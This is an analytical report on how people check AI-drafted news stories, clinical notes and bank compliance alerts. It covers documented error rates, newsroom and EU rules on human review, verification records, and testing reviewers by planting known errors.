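A reporter's notes are not an adequate substitute for the original when an editor checks a quotation. Benj Edwards, the reporter responsible for the Ars Technica article, says he tried to extract passages from an engineer's blog post with one AI tool, which refused, and then pasted the post into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase in his notes and used it as a quotation. An editor who compared the article with those notes would have found that the wording matched. Comparing it with the blog post, which was online, would have exposed the error.

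The second step has become harder, because a fake source can answer emails convincingly. Science's editors and the people quoted in its story had dealt with the false Williams only by email. The magazine now plans to speak to writers by telephone and video, though its managing news editor doubts this is a perfect system. After publishing three pieces by a writer who apparently did not exist, the Ottawa Citizen now requires new opinion contributors to meet a staff journalist in person. If an expert claims to work at a university, a journalist can call the number in the staff directory, which is easier than arranging a meeting and avoids relying on contact details the supposed expert provided.

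For the third step, Harbinger passes on Rosenbaum's advice to open every link an AI system supplies and confirm that the quoted words appear on the page. A working link is not enough, since the Broussard quotation was genuine but had the wrong source. The fourth step would have restored the economists' caveat in Berlingske. The fifth covers AI changes made during editing. It would also have caught the stray chatbot remarks in the Telegraph and on Bristol Live's Facebook page, which anyone who read the final text would have seen.

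The sequence would not reliably detect copied text. In January 2026 the New York Times published a book review into which a freelancer's AI tool had inserted material from a Guardian review of the same novel. Every fact in the review could have been correct, so checking the facts might not have exposed the copying. A reader noticed the resemblance, which a search for matching phrases might have found before publication.

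### What newsroom rules ask for

Large news organisations disagree about whether AI may write text for publication. The rules in the table come from Tobitt and CJR.

| Organisation | Rule or stated position | Recent case |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | By default, nobody may use generative AI to write article text; exceptions need approval | Added a note to a Harvard professor's column after learning that he had used AI to condense his draft |
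| Wall Street Journal | A journalist reviews work that includes AI inputs; no published AI guidelines for outside contributors | Defended a column that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI |
| New York Times | Freelances may not submit text that generative AI produced, modified or enhanced, or put their text into such tools | Corrected an invented quotation in a story by its own Canada bureau chief |

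The Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal reached opposite conclusions about similar conduct within two weeks. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* that the Journal lets opinion authors write with AI without requiring them to disclose it. Its opinion editor, Paul Gigot, said the important questions are whether a piece reflects the author's original argument and whether the author has the standing to make it. Both papers were deciding who should count as the writer, and neither decision helps a reader judge whether the figures in a column are right.

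The New York Times criticised its bureau chief for failing to check what the AI tool returned, but did not say that using the tool was wrong. Days later it reminded freelancers of a much stricter rule, which bans AI text in their work, though a spokesperson said the reminder was unrelated. The bureau chief is a member of staff, so that ban would not have prevented the error.

Ars Technica's revised guidelines deal more directly with the failures in the tracker. Any statement attributed to a named source must come from the reporter's own work with interviews, transcripts or documents, and reporters may not use AI to extract or summarise such material. Following this rule would have prevented the invented quotations at Ars Technica, the New York Times and Berlingske. But the reporters at Ars Technica and Berlingske broke AI policies that were already in place, so another written rule may achieve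 little unless someone enforces it.

European publishers have another reason to document their review, because EU law exempts some AI-generated text from labelling if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

Rules about sources are easier to enforce than bans on AI writing. An editor enforcing a ban has to establish how someone wrote a text, often with detection software that the Mississippi Free Press editor considers unreliable. One detector rated Druckenmiller's column entirely AI-written, but he denied that AI had written all of it. An editor can enforce the Ars Technica rule by asking for the recording or document behind each quotation and holding the story until the reporter supplies it.

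## What monitoring and surveys of everyday use show in clinics and compliance departments

Clinics and banks rarely publish the errors in their AI-drafted work, and many countries forbid banks from telling customers that they have been reported to the authorities. Evidence about everyday review therefore comes from software logs, audits, interviews and staff's ratings of their own drafts.

### How often drafted visit notes are wrong

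An *ambient scribe* is software that captures the conversation between clinician and patient, transcribes it and drafts a visit note from the transcript. Kuhn explains in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (2026) that each stage works only from the output of the one before, so errors carry forward. If the transcript assigns the doctor's question about chest pain to the patient, the note may record chest pain as a symptom. The software also has no record of a rash that the doctor saw but did not mention aloud.

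At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and rated 356 of the drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports omissions in 18% of the rated drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. Another 9.3% included something from the conversation that did not belong in the note or came from a different speaker. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error that the physician considered a serious or imminent risk if nobody corrected it. These errors included a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient who did not have it, a wrong dose in the treatment plan and the omission of a CT scan that the physician had discussed.

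If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained a serious error. The rates are probably too low, because the physicians were volunteers rating notes from their own visits, and any error they overlooked would not appear in the ratings. But the omission rate may be too high, because the survey asked whether the draft left out anything the physician would have included, which is partly a matter of taste. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also relies on clinicians auditing their own notes, and describes hallucinations and omissions as infrequent.

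Other studies found more errors. Kuhn cites one in which 70% of draft notes contained at least one error, and another in which scribes omitted or misstated an average of 26.3% of the key clinical elements. These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank products. Kuhn also cites a simulated test of five products in which omissions made up about three quarters of all errors.

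In the Canadian province of Ontario, a procurement agency tested scribes before approving them for doctors to buy, and public auditors later reviewed the results. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) covers the 20 products that the agency approved. The agency had given each vendor the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes:

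- Nine of the 20 products made something up, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that the doctor had found no masses.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

These figures are shares of products rather than notes, and two recordings are too few to estimate an error rate. The vendors produced their notes offline, so they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result. Accuracy counted for 4% of the total score and had no minimum mark, while a vendor's presence in Ontario counted for 30%.

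Guidelines in Ontario told doctors to review the AI-drafted notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. In response to the Auditor General's audit, a minister said that doctors make the final decisions (CP24, 2026). That is true in law, but the minister's reassurance depends on doctors reviewing the notes, and the audit had found no mechanism for confirming that they did. The Auditor General recommended that the software require confirmation, and the agency agreed to study whether this is feasible. A confirmation click might remind a doctor to read the note, but it would only be another form of sign-off.

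### Why a low edit rate is ambiguous

Scribe software can record how much of a draft the clinician changes, and this edit rate might be used as a rough measure of review. In the Davis pilot, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, with averages for individual physicians ranging from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unchanged.

A physician who changes 2% of the words may have received an excellent draft or may not have read it. The percentage of words changed also doesn't show how important the changes were. In a 400-word note, correcting a dose or inserting "not" before "allergic" changes one word, or 0.25%. Rewriting two paragraphs in a more personal style might change 30% and leave the wrong dose in place. In the simulation of AI-drafted patient replies, some physicians edited a faulty draft and sent it with the error still in it.

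Leaving a note unedited does not prove carelessness either. Physicians at Davis gave full marks to 68% of the drafts they rated, so the 14.9% they left unedited could all have been sound. The ear, nose and throat specialists gave full marks to all 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34% of the words in the notes for which the vendor supplied editing data. Family physicians changed about 8%. The specialists were presumably rewriting drafts they considered accurate.

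In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 users at the University of California, Irvine, about why they changed drafts. Seventeen mentioned keeping the record accurate, 26 making the note more professional or quicker to read, and 25 billing, legal or evidentiary requirements. For example, one oncologist's draft needed a full list of details about consent before the clinic could bill for the discussion. Most participants were heavy users of the tool, so people who tried it and gave up may have had other complaints.

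A separate study, *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes edited by Irvine clinicians. Of the 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests, procedures and other orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and 26% diagnoses. Changes of terminology or tone were much less common. Clinicians therefore correct and add clinical facts, but the sample contained only edited notes, so it cannot show how many notes were accepted unread.

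None of these three studies compared the signed note with a recording of the visit, so none gives a catch rate. To get one, a hospital would need the recording, the draft and the signed note for a random sample of visits. An independent clinician would list the errors in the draft and count how many remained after signing. The comparison would also reveal errors that the physician introduced while editing.

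Edit rates are useful for spotting changes even without recordings. If a physician's average falls from 15% to 2% in a month when the vendor has not updated the software, a supervisor has reason to look at some notes. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes for this purpose.

### Where the time goes

AI scribes save clinicians a little time. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* summarises a study by Rotenstein and colleagues of 8,581 clinicians at five US institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe. Adopters' documentation time fell by 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours relative to the trend among non-adopters. For a clinician who sees 16 patients in that time, the saving is one minute per note, so an extra minute spent checking each note would cancel it.

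AI-drafted replies to patients' messages have saved even less. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) covers 919 replies that 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital sent in spring 2024. For each message, the clinician could start from GPT-4's draft or a blank page.

| | Blank page | Draft, with at least a tenth of its text kept |
|---|---|---|
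| Number of replies | 390 | 227 |
| Median time before starting the reply | 34 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Median time writing | 88 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Median total time | 157 seconds | 153 seconds |
| Median length of the reply sent | 34 words | 54 words |

Clinicians also opened 302 drafts and discarded nearly all the text, so they made real use of a draft in only about a quarter of the 919 replies. In those, they wrote faster but spent longer reading first, and the difference in total time could easily be due to chance. Clinicians chose when to use the draft, so they may have reserved it for the messages it suited best.

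Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues take their results as a sign of safe use, but they did not measure errors. The extra 19 seconds before starting a reply could have been spent checking the draft against the patient's message or just reading more text. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a similar pattern in Tai-Seale and colleagues' US study of 10,679 replies, where physicians with access to drafts read for longer, took as long as before to reply and sent longer messages.

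According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, measured time savings from AI drafts in live pilots were inconsistent, yet many clinicians felt that the drafts had reduced their burden. Starting from a draft may take less effort, but a hospital that used clinicians' impressions to decide how many more patients to book would probably book too many.

The Davis and Dutch data are from 2024. Current models make fewer mistakes, though clinicians may also check their drafts less carefully.

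### A checking sequence for a clinical note

A clinician needs something other than the draft to check it against. The best source is the recording, if the clinic keeps it. The transcript is weaker, because the scribe may have misheard the patient and then accurately summarized the wrong words. Clinicians can check many details against the prescription, medication list, test orders and earlier records. For the rest, they must rely on memory, which fades over a day of appointments. AHRQ, a US government agency for health-care research, warns that clinicians who use scribes may remember patients less well than if they had written the notes themselves. Clinicians therefore have good reason to check each note before seeing the next patient.

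The errors in the table come from the Davis and Irvine studies, the Ontario audit and two further sources. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a clinic's experience with a scribe working in Dutch. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a video-enabled scribe on simulated medication histories and found errors in 2% of the data points. The example for the side of the body is hypothetical.

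| What to check | Compare it with | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | Prescription and current medication list | *Pantoprazole*, a stomach medicine, became *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care" |
| Dose, strength and frequency | Prescription or packet | 160 mg instead of 145 mg |
| Side of the body | Examination, scan report or referral | The right knee in the note, the left on the referral |
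| Negations and degree of certainty | Recording or memory, and the allergy list | "No known allergies" for a patient allergic to prawns; a possible diagnosis written as a definite one |
| Whose history it is | Recording or memory, and earlier records | A spouse's organ transplant recorded as the patient's |
| Things never said or done | Orders placed, and findings from the examination | "No masses found", although nobody had mentioned any |
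| Things left out | A short list made before opening the draft | The patient's weight loss and fatigue |

The step in the last row has to come first. Before opening the draft, the clinician can briefly write down why the patient came, anything worrying and what they agreed to do. A missing negative answer, such as "no fever", is especially easy to overlook, and several Irvine clinicians said they often had to add ones the scribe had left out.

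A clinician with little time should check the treatment plan and medication first, because other staff act on them and a wrong dose can reach the patient the same day. Clumsy wording in the history can wait, since it may never matter. This order is based on errors that clinicians have reported, but none of these studies tested whether it helps them catch a larger share of errors.

### Whether clinicians lose the skill to check

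In some colonoscopies, AI software marks possible growths on the screen while a physician examines the bowel. Researchers have looked in this setting for a loss of skill that could make clinicians worse reviewers.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 physicians were all experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

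Before AI was introduced, physicians found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 unaided colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 unaided colonoscopies (22.4%). The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained statistically significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The study had no comparison group of centres without the software, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have contributed to the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions seasonal variation and changes in patient mix. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre, suggests workload as a possible cause. The centres performed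 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers did not report how long physicians spent inspecting the bowel. This makes the workload explanation hard to dismiss, because physicians with nearly twice as many patients may have hurried, and hurrying would lower detection just as lost skill would. Zhou also finds it unclear how patients ended up in the group without AI. The rate of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change.

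A larger study from Norway found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 physicians through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The table shows how often the physicians found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Physicians | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
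|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the inexperienced group performed no better or worse after using AI than before. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, so the study does not rule out some loss of skill. But it suggests that a loss as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely, at least for polyps of this size. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size, and physicians used to the software might miss mainly small ones.

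Skill loss after a few months of AI use is therefore possible but unproven. Both studies also concern spotting growths in a moving image. A physician who signs scribe notes still talks to the patient and makes the diagnosis, so they keep practising many of the skills needed to check the note. The risk seems greater for a junior compliance analyst who has only edited AI narratives and never investigated an account alone.

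### How compliance staff review a drafted alert

An analyst who receives an alert about a customer's transactions either closes it or passes it to an investigator. If the activity still looks suspicious, a US bank generally has to report it within 30 days of detecting it. An AI system can draft the alert narrative and recommend a decision, leaving the analyst to approve both.

Suppose an alert concerns a café that deposited more cash than usual in July. The AI narrative attributes the rise to summer trade and recommends closing the alert. The explanation is plausible, and an analyst with forty more alerts to clear might accept it. But the account shows eleven deposits of between $9,000 and $9,900, each just under the US threshold for reporting cash deposits, and the customer's file shows that the café closes for all of July. The analyst would find both facts within minutes by opening the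 account and the file, but rereading the narrative would not reveal them.

Sanctions screening software compares names in customer records and payments with official lists, and many matches are people who merely share a name with someone listed. An AI draft might recommend dismissing a match because the dates of birth differ. To check this, an analyst has to compare the identity document with the list entry, which may give several dates of birth, aliases and spellings. The date in the bank's system may also be a typing error. If the dismissal is wrong, the payment goes through and the bank may not be able to recover it.

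None of the trials or field studies described so far measured how many wrong narratives compliance staff catch. The clinical figures cannot be used instead, because a physician was present at the conversation that the note describes, whereas an analyst has usually never met the customer. The analyst cannot check the draft against memory but can check it against complete transaction records, which are a better source.

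### What financial supervisors expect

Regulators have largely applied existing duties to AI. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, told its members in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. In its oversight report for 2026, it suggested that firms log prompts and outputs, track which model version they used, and have people regularly check the output for errors and bias. The 2011 US banking guidance on model risk called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who are independent enough to object and influential enough to bring about change.

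The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has relied on existing rules, including those that hold named senior managers accountable, instead of writing separate rules for AI. From July 2027, the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation will require meaningful human intervention in certain automated decisions, such as refusing a customer.

These expectations mostly concern procedure. A bank could keep complete logs and appoint a capable committee to challenge the model and still not know how many wrong narratives its analysts approve. To find out, it has to reinvestigate some alerts from the beginning.

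### A checking sequence for an alert

The analyst should work from the bank's records towards the narrative:

1. Open the transactions. Confirm the dates, amounts, totals and names of the other parties, and look for patterns before reading the explanation.
2. Open the customer's file. Check that the occupation, business and expected activity fit the transactions.
3. Test the reason for closing the alert. If the narrative describes transfers as wages, look for employees, regular amounts and regular dates. Then look for a fact that would prove the reason wrong.
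4. Look beyond the alert for linked accounts, earlier alerts and other customers with the same address or telephone number.
5. For a sanctions match, compare every available identifier with the current list entry, including aliases.
6. Have someone else reinvestigate a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the narrative or the first decision.

The analyst's final judgement matters most where AI recommends closing an alert, because nobody may look at a wrongly closed alert again. If the analyst wrongly passes an alert on, an investigator will probably notice the mistake.

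The sample has to be large enough to find rare mistakes. Suppose a bank closes 10,000 alerts a year and 1% of those decisions are wrong. A random sample of 100 would contain no wrong decisions about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100), and a sample of 300 about 5% of the time. If the second investigator recognises only 70% of wrong decisions, the bank needs a sample of about 430 to have the same 95% chance of finding at least one. Finding no wrong decisions in a sample of 300 is still compatible with roughly 100 wrong closures in the year.

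Whenever a bank reports a customer to the authorities, it can also reopen the alerts it had closed on that customer and see what the narratives left out. These cases may reveal a type of mistake that the AI system keeps making, but they are not a random sample, so the bank cannot use them to estimate an error rate.

### What workplace surveys can add

Surveys cover far more occupations than the clinical studies, but their headlines can be hard to reconcile, as two from TechRadar in October 2026 show. *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work* (Cawley, 2026) suggests that people check AI output at great length. Ten days later, TechRadar reported in the headline of *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* (Cawley, 2026) that "barely any workers" verify AI output.

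Both headlines could be true. People can spend hours fixing visibly poor text without opening a source, much as the editors of Rosenbaum's book made thousands of changes but left invented quotations in place. The headlines could also reflect different samples or differently worded questions. A question about "reviewing AI output" could cover either correcting the text or verifying it.

A survey's sponsor may also have a stake in the result. A company that sells training or checking software benefits from a finding that workers do not check AI drafts, while a company that sells drafting tools benefits from the opposite finding. A sponsored result can still be true, but readers should look for the full questionnaire and how the company recruited respondents before relying on a percentage.

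Even an independent survey with a good sample records only what people say they do or intend to do. Employees whose employer requires them to check AI output have a reason to say they always do. They may also believe that reading a draft carefully counts as checking it. The physicians in the simulation of patient replies mostly trusted the AI despite missing many of its errors.

It would be better to ask about a specific occasion, such as "Which sources did you open before you approved your last AI draft?" An employer could then compare the answers with its document logs for the same day.

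## What a verification record should contain and what it proves

Without a record, an employer cannot compare the checking staff say they did with the checking they actually did. European law now defines human review in some detail but requires little proof that it took place.

### What European law counts as review

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required publishers to label AI-generated or AI-altered text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. They can omit the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The rule covers a newspaper's AI summary of a council decision and a listed company's report to investors. It does not cover private professional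 correspondence, such as replies to patients, or internal documents, such as alert narratives.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define human review as the "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Review must include at least fact-checking. Editorial control requires someone with the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds. Spell-checking, automated review, cursory approval and merely having an editorial policy do not count. In one of the Commission's examples of inadequate review, a second AI system edits a website's articles and a human editor checks only the grammar.

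The exception also lapses if AI makes a substantive change after the review. Suppose an editor approves a story, and an AI tool then shortens it for the website and cuts "provisional" from "provisional figures". The publisher then has to label the shorter version or, presumably, have someone review it again. Correcting a comma would probably not count as substantive, but the boundary is unclear.

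The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission (2026) approved their content in July but deferred formal adoption until every language version was ready.

### A policy without a log

Publishers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to demonstrate that they comply. For signatories, enforcement will focus on whether they keep its commitments, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The final text, published in June (European Commission, 2026), requires signatories outside the media to name whoever holds editorial responsibility and to describe the measures and staff that ensure adequate review. They do not have to document individual reviews, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) also notes. Media companies already subject to editorial standards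 can rely on their existing procedures.

The first draft, which the European Commission (2025) published in December, went further and called for the date of each review and approval and a reference to the final approved version. The European Commission's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that the experts in charge made elements voluntary where these went beyond the Act. The explanation does not mention review records specifically, but it would fit this change.

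Journalists' unions had objected to the first draft on grounds of press freedom. The Swedish Union of Journalists and Norwegian Union of Journalists' *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026) argues that the law already holds editors responsible, and that making documentation a condition of the exception would allow indirect government oversight of editorial decisions. The Act's wording supports the unions, because it requires a review but does not mention a record. A date and a file name would also have proved little, since they show that someone approved a text but not that anyone checked it.

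However, a policy alone is not enough under the Commission's guidelines, though it is most of what the Commission's Code requires. A regulator cannot tell from the policy whether anyone reviewed a particular article. Without a reference to the approved version, it is also hard to establish whether AI changed the text after approval, which publishers should watch for under the guidelines. The human rights organisation WITNESS called more generally for stronger compliance mechanisms and public access to data in its *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice* (2026).

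The lack of a log requirement is easier to defend for newspapers than for a listed company that posts an AI-drafted sustainability report, where press freedom is hardly at stake. The Code already treats media companies separately, so its drafters could have kept the date and version requirements for everyone else. Publishers of either kind may still keep a fuller record voluntarily, which would help them if a regulator asked about a particular article.

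### Automation bias in Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias.

This duty does not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline for many of these systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new start dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists automatic logging and human oversight among the postponed duties. The delay was partly because technical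 standards were late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date.

Most tools that draft briefs or news copy will probably fall outside Article 14 even then. Where it does apply, awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since even the physicians with AI training in Qazi and colleagues' first trial followed flawed advice. A provider that warns about automation bias in its manual may make overseers more aware of it without helping them find more errors.

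### Meaningful involvement in decisions about people

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a separate test. It restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the refusal of a loan. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22. A company cannot avoid the restriction by adding a token human reviewer. EU regulators' 2018 guidance calls for oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

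Heavy reliance on a score can also bring a decision under Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The agency therefore could not avoid the article simply because a bank employee made the final choice.

The UK replaced Article 22 with new provisions on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. The test is still whether a human was meaningfully involved. Chambers, a legal directory, says that in practice this means active and genuine involvement by someone who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it.

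The ICO, the UK regulator, published its interpretation for consultation in March in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The contents page of the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming in mid-November. Practice appears to lag behind the law. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers and found that they often relied on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight. The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) also refers to evidence of inconsistent practice on meaningful human involvement.

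These tests concern final judgement more than verification. A loan officer may have full authority, read an AI summary attentively and think hard about the applicant. But if the summary gives the wrong income and the officer never opens the payslips, the bank still wrongly refuses the loan, despite the human involvement. A useful record therefore has to cover both the officer's power to decide and the checks made before the decision.

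### A record for one news story

Suppose an AI system drafts a 300-word story about a town council's vote to close a swimming pool. The editor has the draft minutes, a finance report and a recording of the meeting. Before opening the story, she reads the finance report and notes that the story should include the yearly saving and the cost of redundancies. She then logs each factual statement in the story.

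| Statement in the draft | Source opened | Result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council voted 7 to 5 for closure | Draft minutes, item 6 | Wrong: 7 to 4, with one abstention | Corrected |
| Closure will save €240,000 a year | Finance report, page 12 | Right, but omits €90,000 in redundancy costs | Costs added |
| A councillor said: "We have run out of options" | Recording, 41:20 | Exact words, in context | None |
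| The pool will close on 31 March | Draft minutes, item 6 | Confirmed | None |
| Residents broadly support the decision | All three sources | No support found | Deleted |
| The pool opened in 1974 | None; archive closed | Not checked | None |

This log is the core of the verification record. The full record puts it in context, and each field supports a different conclusion.

| Field | Entry | What it helps to prove | What it leaves open |
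|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Reviewed version 2, approved version 3, published version 5 | Which text the editor saw | Whether that text was accurate |
| Tool | Name and model version; prompt saved; input was the minutes and finance report | What the AI system had to work from | Whether it used the input correctly |
| Reviewer and authority | Duty news editor, who may change or reject any story | That someone with power to stop publication was responsible | Whether she felt free to use that power |
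| Statements checked | Five of six | How much of the draft the review covered | Whether the list itself is complete |
| Source opened | Page, item or time for each statement | Where another person can repeat the check | Whether she read the passage properly |
| Result | Two confirmed, one wrong, one incomplete, one unsupported, one unchecked | What she concluded about each statement | Whether her conclusion was right |
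| Changes | One correction, one addition, one deletion | That the review altered the text | Whether she missed other errors |
| Reason for decision | Publish: main facts confirmed, opening date low-risk | That she weighed the remaining doubt | Whether others would agree |
| Later edits | AI tool shortened the story and cut the redundancy costs; editor restored them, checked the text again and approved version 5 | That the approval covers what readers saw | Whether anyone edited the text outside the system |

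Software can protect the version field by storing a *hash* of each file, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters a single character. If the published file has the same hash as version 5, it contains exactly the text the editor approved. A match is not evidence that the text is accurate.

The tool field could have revealed the missing input in the Berlingske case. In the swimming pool example, the list of inputs shows that the AI system never had the recording, so the councillor's quotation needed special care.

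Precise entries are more useful than general ones. Another editor can test "Recording, 41:20" in less than a minute, but nobody can test "quotations checked". A manager could pick 20 confirmed statements at random each month and have someone else open the sources. If the sources support all 20, that is reassuring but not conclusive, because up to about one in seven of the entries could still be false. At that rate, a sample of 20 would contain no false entries about 5% of the time (0.86 to the power of 20).

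The time of each entry also matters, because a log the editor filled in while checking is better evidence than one she reconstructed after a complaint. Document systems can record when someone opened a file and for how long. These records don't prove that anyone read the file, but if a 60-page judgment was open for only eight seconds, that is fairly good evidence that nobody read it.

The entry for 1974 may be the most honest in the record because it shows that the editor had not confirmed the date. Without it, a reader would assume that she had. A colleague can now check the archive on Monday, and a later correction will not cast doubt on the rest of her work, although deleting the date would have been safer still.

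The same fields work for other documents, and the checking sequences for briefs, clinical notes and alerts show which statements to list. If the clinic has deleted the recording, a clinician may have to enter "memory" as the source for a note, which is weak evidence but better than a false reference to the recording. AI scribes save too little time per note for a clinician to fill in nine fields, so software should enter the version, tool, reviewer, changes and later edits automatically. The clinician would log only the most important checks, such as medication and dose, and anything left unresolved. A lawyer filing an important brief, however, has reason to record every authority.

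### Why a 98% acceptance rate proves little

Managers often want a single figure, and the acceptance rate is easy to calculate. If reviewers approve 980 of 1,000 drafts without correcting an error, the rate is 98%. With that rate, the tool may be excellent, or the reviewers may be approving whatever they see. All three cases in the table give the same figure.

| Case | Wrong drafts in 1,000 | Drafts stopped | Wrong drafts stopped | Catch rate | Wrong drafts released |
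|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, careful reviewer | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 0 |
| Weaker tool, weak reviewer | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20% | 80 |
| Weaker tool, drafts stopped at random | 100 | 20 | 2 | 2% | 98 |

A verification record helps rule out the last case, because it shows whether the stopped drafts contained real errors. It cannot distinguish the first two cases. In both, the reviewer stopped 20 drafts for good reasons, and the 80 errors in the second case are missing from the record because nobody noticed them.

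A manager can tell these reviewers apart by planting errors. Suppose the manager puts one known error into each of 20 extra drafts and a reviewer catches 14. The estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. That interval is far too wide to show whether the reviewer is good or mediocre, but the 14 catches do show that the reviewer isn't simply approving everything. If the reviewer caught 70 out of 100, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 79%.

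The catch rate also gives an estimate of the errors that got through, which the acceptance rate does not show. If the reviewer found real errors in 20 of the 1,000 ordinary drafts and catches 70% of errors, there were probably about 29 wrong drafts (20 ÷ 0.7), of which about 9 were released. Using the ends of the interval for the catch rate, the number released could be between about 3 and 24.

The estimate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to find than real ones. For example, a law firm's reviewers may catch 19 of 20 made-up cases because a database lookup exposes them, but this doesn't show how well they would catch a brief that misdescribes a real case. The firm should plant several kinds of error, including omissions, modelled on mistakes that it or others have made. However, splitting the test by type makes each result less precise. A reviewer who catches all five planted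 omissions could still have a true catch rate for omissions as low as 48%.

Managers also need to include untouched drafts in the test and count how many of them the reviewer wrongly changes.

### Lessons from airport screening

Airports have planted fake threats to test baggage screeners for decades. *Threat image projection* software adds images of weapons or explosives to X-ray images of real luggage during normal screening. The screener has to respond as if the threat were real. The software then reveals that the threat was fake and whether the screener caught it. Because the threat exists only on the screen, missing it puts nobody in danger.

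In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) studied whether threat image projection results are good enough to judge individual screeners. They recommended combining results over time to get a large enough sample, using a large and representative library of threat images, and allowing for how difficult each image is. A knife edge-on in a crowded suitcase, for example, is much harder to spot than one lying flat in an empty bag. Their advice also applies to document review. If a manager tests two reviewers on different planted errors, the difference in their scores may mostly reflect how hard the errors were to find.

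Planting errors may also improve detection, but this is less certain. Planting makes errors more common and gives reviewers feedback, a combination that raised both detection and false alarms in experiments by Wolfe and colleagues. Any benefit may last only as long as the planting does, so a catch rate measured during a test may overstate what reviewers achieve in months without one. This is a reason to plant a few errors all year instead of many in one week.

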